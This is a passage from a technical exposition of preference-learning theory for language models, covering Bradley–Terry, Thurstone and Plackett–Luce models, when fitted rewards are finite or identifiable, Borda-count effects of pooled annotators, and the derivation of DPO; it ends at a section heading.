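Thurstone gave his scores normal noise. In the simplest version of his model, known as Case V, every item's noise has the same spread, and the difference between two noise terms is again normal. If we measure rewards in units of the standard deviation of that difference, the model is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Because $\Phi$ is strictly increasing, comparisons again determine rewards up to $f(x)$.

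The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models give slightly different results when we combine probabilities. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7, and B beats C with probability 0.7. In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply, so the odds of A over C are (0.7/0.3)² = 5.44, which is a probability of 0.845. In Thurstone's model, differences add. A probability of 0.7 corresponds to a difference of 0.5244, so the difference between A and C is 1.0488, and A beats C with probability $\Phi(1.0488)$, which is about 0.853.

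Dawkins (1969) proposed a third model, in which each option has a threshold and a person's level of excitation fluctuates. If the level exceeds only one threshold, the person chooses that option. If it exceeds both, the person chooses either with equal probability, and if it exceeds neither, the person waits for another fluctuation. Yellott shows that, for pairs, this model is equivalent to a random utility model with exponentially distributed noise. If the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C are both $p$, with $p \ge 0.5$, then the probability of choosing A over C is $1 - 2(1-p)^2$.

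| A over B, and B over C | A over C, Bradley–Terry | A over C, Thurstone | A over C, Dawkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.680 |
| 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.980 |

Such small gaps are hard to detect. Even if we knew both values of 0.7 exactly, we would need about 8,000 comparisons of A with C to reduce the standard error to 0.004, half the gap between Bradley–Terry and Thurstone. The relative difference is larger for upsets. In the last row, C beats A about once in 82 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in about 190 under Thurstone. According to Yellott, all three models fit Dawkins's own data very well.

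Researchers often choose between them out of convenience or habit. Sun and colleagues give mathematical convenience and a better empirical fit as reasons for using the logistic curve in rating games. *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory* compares Luce's rule with a theory of perception related to Thurstone's, and finds that researchers seem to choose between the two more out of tradition than for theoretical or empirical reasons.

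Shift invariance does not depend on the choice of the sigmoid, so replacing it with another curve does not determine the reward's zero point. In any model where each score is a reward plus noise, and the noise does not depend on the size of the reward, adding the same amount to both scores leaves the higher one higher. This holds even if some responses have noisier scores than others, though the probability then depends on the noise levels as well as the reward difference. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* learns a whole distribution of scores for each response, which can have two peaks if annotators disagree. Shifting both distributions by the same amount, within the permitted range of ratings, still does not change the probability that one score exceeds the other.

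### When a table of probabilities fits the model

The multiplication of odds gives a test that requires no rewards. Take a cycle of items, such as A, B, C and back to A, and multiply the odds of each item over the next. In the Bradley–Terry model the product is

$$\frac{v_A}{v_B} \times \frac{v_B}{v_C} \times \frac{v_C}{v_A} = 1,$$

because every strength appears once on top and once at the bottom. A table of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 fits the model if and only if the product of the odds around every cycle is 1.

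To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose first that the table covers every pair. Pick an item O, give it a reward of 0, and give every other item a reward equal to its log-odds against O. For any two other items $i$ and $j$, the product of the odds around the cycle from $i$ to $j$ to O and back to $i$ is 1. Taking logarithms shows that the log-odds of $i$ over $j$ equal $r_i - r_j$, as the model requires.

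Here are four tables for A, B and C. In each, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.7.

| Probability of A over C | Product of odds around the cycle | Fits Bradley–Terry? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.845 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.853 (Thurstone) | 0.94 | No |
| 0.700 | 2.33 | No |
| 0.400 | 8.17 | No |

Only the last table contains a circular preference. In the third, A is the favourite against both B and C, and B is the favourite against C, so the ranking is clear. The table still fails because A's advantage over C is too small.

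If some pairs have not been compared, checking triangles is not enough. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 0.7, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D. The comparison graph, whose links join the items that people have compared, is then a square with no triangles. The product of the odds around the square is 29.6 instead of 1, so no rewards fit. When the condition holds for every cycle, we can work out the rewards by starting at any item and adding or subtracting log-odds along the links, and every route to an item gives the same reward.

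For three items, the condition also means that the two possible circles of results are equally probable. A beating B, B beating C and C beating A is as likely as A beating C, C beating B and B beating A. Hamilton and colleagues use this to link the condition to league tables. Each team wins once in either circle, so reversing the circle leaves every team's number of wins unchanged. If the numbers of wins contain all the information about the teams' strengths, the two circles must be equally probable. A model that ranks teams using only their total wins, given the fixture list, is therefore a Bradley–Terry model.

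Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that Luce's axiom characterises the model when we observe choices from every possible set, and the product rule does so when we observe choices from every pair. Actual data typically contain neither all sets nor all pairs. The paper gives a condition that characterises the model for any collection of sets, and it also allows probabilities of zero.

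### Winners, losers and independence

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask which distributions of preference triples fit the Bradley–Terry model. Let $P(x, y, y')$ be the probability that a record contains prompt $x$, winner $y$ and loser $y'$. Among records that compare these two responses, the odds that $y$ wins are $P(x,y,y')/P(x,y',y)$. They prove that the preferences fit the model if and only if each response can be given a positive strength $h$ such that, whenever two responses are compared in the data, the odds equal the ratio of their strengths. When both orders of each pair have positive probability, this is equivalent to the cycle condition, because the strengths cancel around any cycle.

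Their main theorem gives a way of generating data that always fits. Suppose that, for a given prompt, we draw the winner from a distribution $p_+$ and the loser independently from another distribution $p_-$. The odds become

$$\frac{p_+(y \mid x)\,p_-(y' \mid x)}{p_+(y' \mid x)\,p_-(y \mid x)} = \frac{p_+(y \mid x)/p_-(y \mid x)}{p_+(y' \mid x)/p_-(y' \mid x)},$$

so $h$ is the ratio $p_+/p_-$, and a suitable reward is $r(x,y) = \log(p_+(y \mid x)/p_-(y \mid x))$. For example, let three responses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 among winners and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 among losers. Their strengths are 3, 1 and 0.2, and the odds of the first over the second are 3 to 1. The same odds come directly from the records, since the first beats the second in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of them and loses to it in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%.

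A developer can make winners and losers independent by taking winners from a good model and losers from a bad one. In ordinary annotation, both responses come from the same model before anyone picks a winner, so the winner and loser are generally not independent. The preferences may still fit Bradley–Terry. Pukdee and colleagues prove that whenever they do, some distribution with independent winners and losers has the same preferences, but the actual data need not follow that distribution.

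The formula $\log(p_+/p_-)$ assigns a definite number to each response, but its zero point depends on how the developer sampled the losers. In the example, the average strength over the losers is 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1, and it is always 1 with this formula when every possible winner can also appear as a loser. If the developer instead drew all three losers equally often and adjusted the winners to keep the same odds, all three rewards would fall by 0.34, even though the responses would be no worse.

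### Rankings

The Plackett–Luce model of rankings follows from both theories. Luce's axiom gives the probability of each successive choice from the responses that remain. If a judge ranks $K$ responses in the order $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_K$, the probability of that ranking is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(r_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp(r_j)} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j>k} \exp(r_j - r_k)}.$$

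The right-hand side comes from dividing the top and bottom of each fraction by $\exp(r_k)$, and it contains only reward differences.

With Gumbel noise, the judge sorts the noisy scores, and this gives the same formula. Replacing each noisy score $u$ with $e^{-u}$ turns the highest score into the lowest number. These numbers behave like finishing times in a race, exponentially distributed with a rate equal to each response's strength. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so after the first response finishes, the remaining times of the others are distributed as if the race had just begun. Second place is therefore again a Luce choice among the responses that remain.

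Yellott discusses Luce's proof that choices of the highest and the lowest noisy score cannot both obey the axiom unless all options are equally probable. For prompt A, a judge with Gumbel scores picks the response with reward 0 as the worst of the three with probability 0.603. The probability would be 0.574 if choices of the worst obeyed the axiom and matched the same pairwise probabilities. A developer who asks annotators to eliminate the worst response first may therefore need a different model from one who asks for the best first. Both models depend only on reward differences.

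### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapts two older extensions that do. Let $d = r_1 - r_2$.

Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold $\alpha$ and declares a tie in that case. Then $y_1$ wins with probability $\sigma(d - \alpha)$, loses with probability $\sigma(-d - \alpha)$, and ties with the remaining probability.

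Davidson (1970) wanted to keep Luce's rule that the odds of a win against a loss equal the ratio of strengths. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of winning and losing, which gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}},$$

where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. The probability of a tie is $2\nu e^{-d/2}$ times this number.

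Chen and colleagues set both models so that equally good responses tie half the time, which means $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$. The results below are for the first two responses to prompt A, with $d = 1.5$.

| Model | First wins | Tie | Second wins | Odds of a win against a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.818 | – | 0.182 | 4.5 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.599 | 0.332 | 0.069 | 8.7 |
| Davidson | 0.461 | 0.436 | 0.103 | 4.5 |

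In translation and summarisation experiments, adding near-equal pairs to ordinary Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) made the trained models worse at the task. Versions of DPO that model ties explicitly could use these pairs without that loss. Ties still give no information about the zero point of the reward, because the probability of a tie depends only on the reward difference $d$. Two excellent responses are as likely to tie as two poor ones with the same reward difference.

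## What a fitted model can recover from comparisons

The proofs so far assumed that the choice probabilities were known. Developers have only a finite list of choices, so they look for the rewards that make that list most probable. The fitted rewards depend on which responses the annotators compared, how often they compared them, and the fitting method, which must determine anything the comparisons do not.

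### The loss and its gradient

If the choices are independent, their probability under a reward function, called its likelihood, is a product with one factor $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ for each triple. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of this product:

$$L(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)).$$

For a single triple, write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the two rewards and $p = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ for the probability of the recorded choice. The derivatives are

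$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l} = 1-p.$$

To lower the loss, gradient descent raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's by the same amount. The two responses to prompt A had rewards of 2.0 and 0.5. If the annotator chose the stronger response, the derivatives have size 0.182, and a step of size 0.1 gives rewards of about 2.018 and 0.482. If the annotator chose the weaker response, the derivatives have size 0.818, because the model gave that choice a lower probability. The rewards add up to 2.5 before and after either step.

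If each response has its own entry in a table of rewards, the average reward for a prompt never changes during training. Tables that start with averages of 0 and 100 still have those averages at the end.

At the minimum of the loss, the derivatives with respect to each response's reward add up to zero across comparisons, so the response's expected number of wins under the model equals its observed number. If one response beats another in $w$ of $n$ comparisons and neither is compared with any other response, then the fitted reward difference $d$ satisfies $\sigma(d) = w/n$, which gives $d = \log(w/(n-w))$.

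### Constraints on the level

Statisticians usually fix the common level of the rewards by requiring them to add up to zero, or by giving one item a reward of zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) covers both with one rule, which requires a weighted sum of the rewards to equal zero and the weights themselves to have a nonzero sum. Weights of 1 and −1 on two items would break this rule because they add up to zero. They would force the two rewards to be equal, which changes the probabilities, and still leave the common level free.

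The choice of constraint changes the standard error of each reward but not the fitted differences. If one response wins 8 of 10 comparisons against another, the fitted difference is 1.386, with a standard error of about 0.79. If the loser's reward is fixed at zero, it has no error, and the winner's reward has an error of 0.79. If the two rewards must add up to zero, they are 0.693 and −0.693, each with an error of 0.40.

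### When the fit is finite

Fixing the level of the rewards is not always enough to determine them. If one response wins all ten comparisons with another, the loss is $10\log(1 + \exp(-d))$, where $d$ is the winner's reward minus the loser's. The loss is 3.13 at a difference of 1, 0.067 at 5 and 0.00045 at 10. It keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it.

In 1957, Lester Ford found the exact condition for the fit to be finite and unique once a constraint fixes the level. However we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints* restates this using a network with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The condition holds if and only if we can follow the arrows from every item to every other. Bradley's taste test meets the condition although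 nobody compared variations 3 and 4, because every pair that people did compare had votes on both sides.

If Ford's condition fails because one group never loses to another, the fitted gap between the groups grows without limit, even if the differences within each group converge. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, use graph theory to analyse such data, in which some fitted probabilities are 0 or 1. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that linking all the items by comparisons is necessary but not sufficient for the condition to hold. Nobody can check the condition until the results are in.

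### Azar's objection and the replies

Language-model data often fail Ford's condition, because annotators typically compare each pair of responses only once. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that the resulting infinite reward differences make the KL penalty ineffective. In the earlier example with two equally probable responses, a policy that always produced one of them had a divergence of 0.69. The penalty is therefore finite for any beta, and an infinite reward difference outweighs it, so the best policy never produces the losing response.

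This can happen even when the true preference is not unanimous. If annotators prefer a response with probability 0.8, it wins its first three comparisons about half the time. With one comparison per prompt, the observed share of wins is always 0 or 1. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes this as mistakenly inferring from a single choice that the preference is certain.

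Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also explain why ordinary RLHF may be less affected. In practice, developers regularise their reward models, which discourages extreme values and keeps the fitted differences finite. Direct Preference Optimization lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, though developers can still stop training early.

A common form of regularisation adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum r^2$ to the loss, with $\lambda > 0$. This makes the minimum always finite and unique. For a single comparison, the fitted difference is about 2.1 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 3.9 with $\lambda = 0.01$, or probabilities of 0.89 and 0.98. The data are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of $\lambda$ determines how strong the preference appears.

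The penalty also fixes the overall level of the rewards by making them sum to zero. Each comparison contributes equal and opposite derivatives for the two rewards being compared, so only the penalty affects the sum. A Bayesian prior centred on zero has the same effect. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) recommend priors when judges make few comparisons or the comparison graph has few links.

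Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own remedy is a different objective, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). It takes the change in the policy's log-odds of the winner over the loser, relative to the reference policy, and penalises the squared distance between that change and a target of $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the target is 1, however one-sided the data are.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can fit IPO's fixed target perfectly and still produce the loser more often than the winner. For example, if the reference policy produces the loser 7.4 times as often as the winner, its log-odds for the winner are −2. A target that adds 1 raises them only to −1, so the fitted policy still produces the loser 2.7 times as often.

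### A free constant for each connected part

A chain of comparisons between two responses fixes the difference between their rewards. Without such a chain, we can add the same constant to the rewards of one response and everything connected to it without changing the probability of any comparison in the data. Each connected part of the comparison graph therefore has its own free constant.

Suppose that one prompt asks for a poem and another for a recipe, and that each has two responses. The first poem beats the second in 8 of 10 comparisons, and the first recipe beats the second in 6 of 10. Write $a$ for the reward difference between the poems and $b$ for the one between the recipes. The loss is

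$$-8\log\sigma(a) - 2\log\sigma(-a) - 6\log\sigma(b) - 4\log\sigma(-b).$$

The formula's value is smallest at $a = \log 4 = 1.386$ and $b = \log 1.5 = 0.405$. It contains no term that links a poem to a recipe, so all the reward functions in the table fit equally well.

| How the levels are set | Poems | Recipes | First poem minus first recipe | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker response at zero | 1.386 and 0 | 0.405 and 0 | 0.98 | 11.73 |
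| Each prompt sums to zero | 0.693 and −0.693 | 0.203 and −0.203 | 0.49 | 11.73 |
| Recipes raised by 10 | 1.386 and 0 | 10.405 and 10 | −9.02 | 11.73 |

The implied probability that a judge would prefer the first poem to the first recipe is 0.73 in the top row, 0.62 in the middle row and 0.0001 in the bottom row. Fitting with a squared penalty and a very small $\lambda$ would give something close to the middle row, but only because the penalty is lower for small numbers, since no one had compared poems with recipes.

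Comparing responses across prompts would remove the ambiguity. If annotators also compared the first poem with the first recipe ten times and chose each five times, the two would have equal rewards. The four responses would then share one free constant. More comparisons within each prompt would only make $a$ and $b$ more precise.

This explains why some papers describe one free constant and others a function $f(x)$. Statisticians who rate chess players usually assume that all players belong to one connected graph, so the ratings share one constant. Separate pools that never play each other would each have their own. Sun and colleagues write that a reward model recovers the true reward up to an additive constant, but their theory allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also mention an additive constant. They omit the prompt from their formulas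 because their argument applies to each prompt separately, so the constant may differ between prompts.

Pukdee and colleagues describe the score as fixed "up to a constant shift", but they compare responses only within a context, so the constant can differ between contexts.

Comparisons determine the rewards for a prompt up to a single constant $f(x)$ only if they link all of its responses, directly or indirectly. If a prompt has four responses and annotators compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth, the responses form two separate groups, and a different constant can be added to each group's rewards without changing the fit.

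### What a shared network adds

A table with a separate reward for each response would be nearly useless for ordinary preference data, because there are too few comparisons. In a typical data set, $N$ responses appear in only $N/2$ comparisons, one for each pair, but estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ of them. Sun and colleagues contrast such data with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of competing language models. It collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. Schools that rank essays by comparison face a milder version of the problem. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 such data sets, which suggested that about ten comparisons per piece of work are generally enough.

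A network can manage with one comparison per response because it computes every reward from the same weights. Take 100 prompts with one comparison each, in which one response contains a worked example and the other doesn't. Suppose that the reward is a weight $w$ for having a worked example, and that the response with the example wins 73 times. The loss is

$$-73\log\sigma(w) - 27\log\sigma(-w),$$

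which is smallest at $w = \log(73/27) = 0.99$. A separate fit to each pair would give 100 infinite differences. The shared weight is finite. It would become infinite again if the response with the example won every time, so a flexible network that can find some feature separating all winners from all losers still needs regularisation.

The same sharing also determines the reward differences between answers to different prompts. Suppose every answer to a mathematics prompt contains a worked example and no answer to a greeting does. The model then gives the mathematics answers a reward 0.99 higher, although no annotator compared them with the answers to greetings. This difference is correct only if a worked example adds as much reward between prompts as within them, which is an assumption about the form of the reward.

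If the model has a weight for a feature of the prompt alone, such as being written in French, that weight adds the same amount to both responses' rewards and cancels. Its gradient is zero, so it keeps its starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. The same is true of a constant added to the network's final output. But a deep network mixes features of the prompt with features of the response, so training on comparisons within prompts can also raise or lower the rewards of all responses to a prompt. The size of this shift depends on the network's design, starting weights and training settings, and it can differ between two networks with identical losses.

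### How fast a network learns

Sun and colleagues prove that such a network can learn the preference probabilities. Their theorem assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers that represents a prompt and its response. It also assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. They measure the error by the KL divergence between the true and fitted probabilities, with a cap on the logarithm so that a few extreme cases cannot make it infinite. Apart from logarithmic factors, their upper bound on this error shrinks with the number of comparisons $n$ as

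$$n^{-s/(s+d)},$$

where $s$ is larger for smoother and more regular problems. The error therefore goes to zero, and the reward differences converge over most of the space of embeddings.

The convergence rate is less reassuring than the limit because it slows sharply as the embedding dimension $d$ grows. With $s = 2$ and $d = 2$, halving this factor in the bound takes four times as many comparisons. With $d = 100$, it takes more than a quadrillion times as many, and the embeddings of language models often have thousands of dimensions. Learning may well be faster than this upper bound if the reward depends on only a few directions in the embedding, but the theorem cannot explain why reward models work with the amounts of data that developers have.

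Reward differences are also harder to recover when one response is much better than the other. When the better response is preferred with probability 0.99, the sigmoid is so flat that a small error in the probability causes an error in the reward difference about 25 times as large as it would at 0.5. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing responses with similar rewards.

Pukdee and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they ask only whether the model puts responses in the right order. An error in the estimated reward difference between two responses cannot reverse their order if the error is smaller than the true difference, so large differences, which they call margins, make ranking easier. In an experiment with 16 artificial items and a known reward, they spaced the scores evenly without changing their order. Networks trained on the evenly spaced scores ranked the items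 more accurately, especially with little data.

The second factor in the analysis is connectivity. It is low if two candidate reward functions can nearly agree on every compared pair and still disagree about responses to the same test prompt. For a table of rewards, it corresponds to a standard measure of how well connected a graph is, and it is zero if the graph is disconnected. With four responses and a fixed number of comparisons, spreading the comparisons evenly over all six pairs gives a value about 3.4 times as high as using only the three links of a chain. The term $f(x)$ has no effect on connectivity because the definition counts only disagreement within a prompt.

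In their artificial data, low connectivity was associated with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Another reward model supplied the correct answers for the test.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
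|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues think these results support both factors. SHP has the smallest margins but gives better results than the two safety data sets, which have much lower connectivity. But there are only four data sets, and HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF yet does not produce higher accuracy. The best result also came from the data set that matches the test.

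### When no rewards fit the probabilities

All of this assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. If it isn't, training still produces rewards. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over all compared pairs, of

$$p^*\log\frac{p^*}{p} + (1-p^*)\log\frac{1-p^*}{1-p},$$

where $p^*$ is the true probability of preferring one response and $p$ is the model's. This is the KL divergence for a choice between two options, and each pair's weight is its share of the comparisons. With unlimited data, a fit therefore gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in this sense.

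In one of the earlier tables that failed the cycle test, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.7. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the nearest Bradley–Terry probabilities are 0.64, 0.64 and 0.76, which are all wrong. If they compare A with C only rarely, the fit approaches 0.70, 0.70 and 0.845, which is right about the common pairs but further off on the rare one. So the fitted rewards depend on how often each pair is compared as well as on the preferences.

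More data cannot remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of artificial preferences so that no rewards could fit them exactly, but kept the nearest fit the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the rewards, measured against that nearest fit, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the probabilities fell only from 0.10 to 0.07, whereas it fell to 0.03 with the unaltered preferences.

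### Pooled annotators and the Borda count

Disagreement among annotators is one reason the model may not fit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when choices depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who the annotator is, the fitted rewards rank the options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives the same ranking. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a squared penalty and equally frequent comparisons of all pairs.

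The property of expected wins explains the result. Without a penalty, the best fit satisfies

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \ne i} p^*_{ij}$$

for every item $i$, where $p^*_{ij}$ is the true probability that $i$ beats $j$. An item with a higher reward has a larger sum on the left, so it must also have more wins on the right. A squared penalty adds a term that also rises with the reward, so the ranking stays the same.

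A Borda count does not reflect how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, who need the information badly. The fitted reward for mentioning the grant is therefore low, even if mentioning it does more good on average.

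In their experiment with artificial data, each option is a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 have a utility equal to their number. Options from 0.8 up have a utility of either twice their number or zero, with equal probability. Option 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than option 0.7, but its Borda count is only 0.5, against 0.8 for option 0.7. The fitted rewards followed the Borda count.

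Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of the options' average utilities. The Borda count recovers this order if the hidden differences act as independent noise with the same distribution for every option, except for some unusual distributions.

One experiment measured the effect of pooling two aims in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. It used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness choices and 25.1% for one trained on both. Predicting a distribution of scores for each answer and using its low end reduced the rate to 13.4%, but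 accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The experiment shows that pooling two aims changes the scores, though it does not test the Borda formula directly.

IPO also uses an average of win probabilities, rewarding each response for its chance of beating others drawn from a chosen distribution. If that distribution is uniform, this average amounts to the Borda count. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting policy that depends on this distribution as well as on the preferences and the reference policy, so sampling still affects the result even though IPO avoids the Bradley–Terry model.

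### A ranking that contradicts a majority

The fitted model can rank two items in the wrong order even when a majority of annotators gets every pair right. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, items A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but annotators find B's advantage over C obvious and A's advantages hard to see. In one version, their log-odds of preferring the better item are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C.

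If they compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A a reward of 0.98, B a reward of 1.11 and C a reward of 0.

| Comparison | Annotators' probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| B over C | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The fitted model ranks B above A, although most annotators prefer A to B, because B has the higher Borda count. B wins 64% of its comparisons on average because it beats C so often, while A wins only 60%. The majority preferences contain no cycle, so checking for one would not reveal the problem. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A do reveal it, because they sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 and the Bradley-Terry model requires them to sum to zero.

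The reversal also depends on which pairs the developer selects. If annotators compared A with B and A with C but never B with C, the graph would still be connected and the model would fit exactly. A's reward would then be 0.4 higher than each of the others, and B and C would appear equally good.

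## What the undetermined prompt term does to a trained policy

A reward term that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty. If we add 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt, every policy's average reward on that prompt rises by 5, so the best policy stays the same. The term can still make training noisier, and it can change the result when developers use rewards for something other than choosing among responses to one prompt.

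### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, write $r_y$ for the reward of response $y$, and again $p_y$ and $q_y$ for its probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. Training maximises the average reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y p_y\left[r_y - \beta\log\frac{p_y}{q_y}\right].$$

Rafailov and colleagues find the maximum by combining the reward and the penalty into one logarithm. Since $r_y = \beta\log\exp(r_y/\beta)$, the expression equals

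$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y p_y\log\frac{p_y}{q_y\exp(r_y/\beta)}.$$

The denominators generally don't add up to 1 across responses, so they don't form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum, the normaliser $Z(x)$, gives one:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta).$$

In terms of this distribution,

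$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy and its score is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

Here is an example with three responses and $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Best policy |
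|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 |
| Third | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 |

The products add up to $Z = 1.733$, and dividing each product by this sum gives the last column. The best policy scores $\log 1.733 = 0.55$, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy and 0.31 for a policy that always gives the first response.

With 5 added, the rewards are 6, 5 and 4. Each product is then about 148 times as large and $Z$ rises to 257.2, but the ratios are the same, so the best policy is still 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. For any term $f(x)$,

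$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp((r(x,y)+f(x))/\beta)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\exp((r(x,y')+f(x))/\beta)} = \frac{\exp(f(x)/\beta)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{\exp(f(x)/\beta)\,Z(x)},$$

and the factor $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ cancels. This is Rafailov and colleagues' Lemma 2, which states that equivalent rewards have the same best policy.

A real network may be unable to represent $\pi_r$ exactly. The conclusion still holds, because every policy the network can represent gains the same average amount from $f(x)$. This assumes that the policy does not influence which prompts it receives. In a conversation, its first answer becomes part of the second prompt. If training adds up the rewards from both turns, it can favour first answers that lead to second prompts with a high $f(x)$.

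### Direct Preference Optimization

The formula for the best policy also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

In the example, the first response has $\log(0.784/0.5) = 0.45$, and adding $\log Z = 0.55$ recovers its reward of 1.

The obstacle to using this formula directly is $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. But $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we substitute the formula into the sigmoid:

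$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO replaces $\pi_r$ with the network in training, $\pi_\theta$, and gives each response an implicit reward:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)].$$

Direct preference optimisation minimises the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, with $r_\theta$ in place of a separate reward model. Each step is still weighted by the probability that the rewards assign to the wrong choice, as it is when training a reward model. But the step now raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weight, the language model degenerated.

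### The reward that DPO selects

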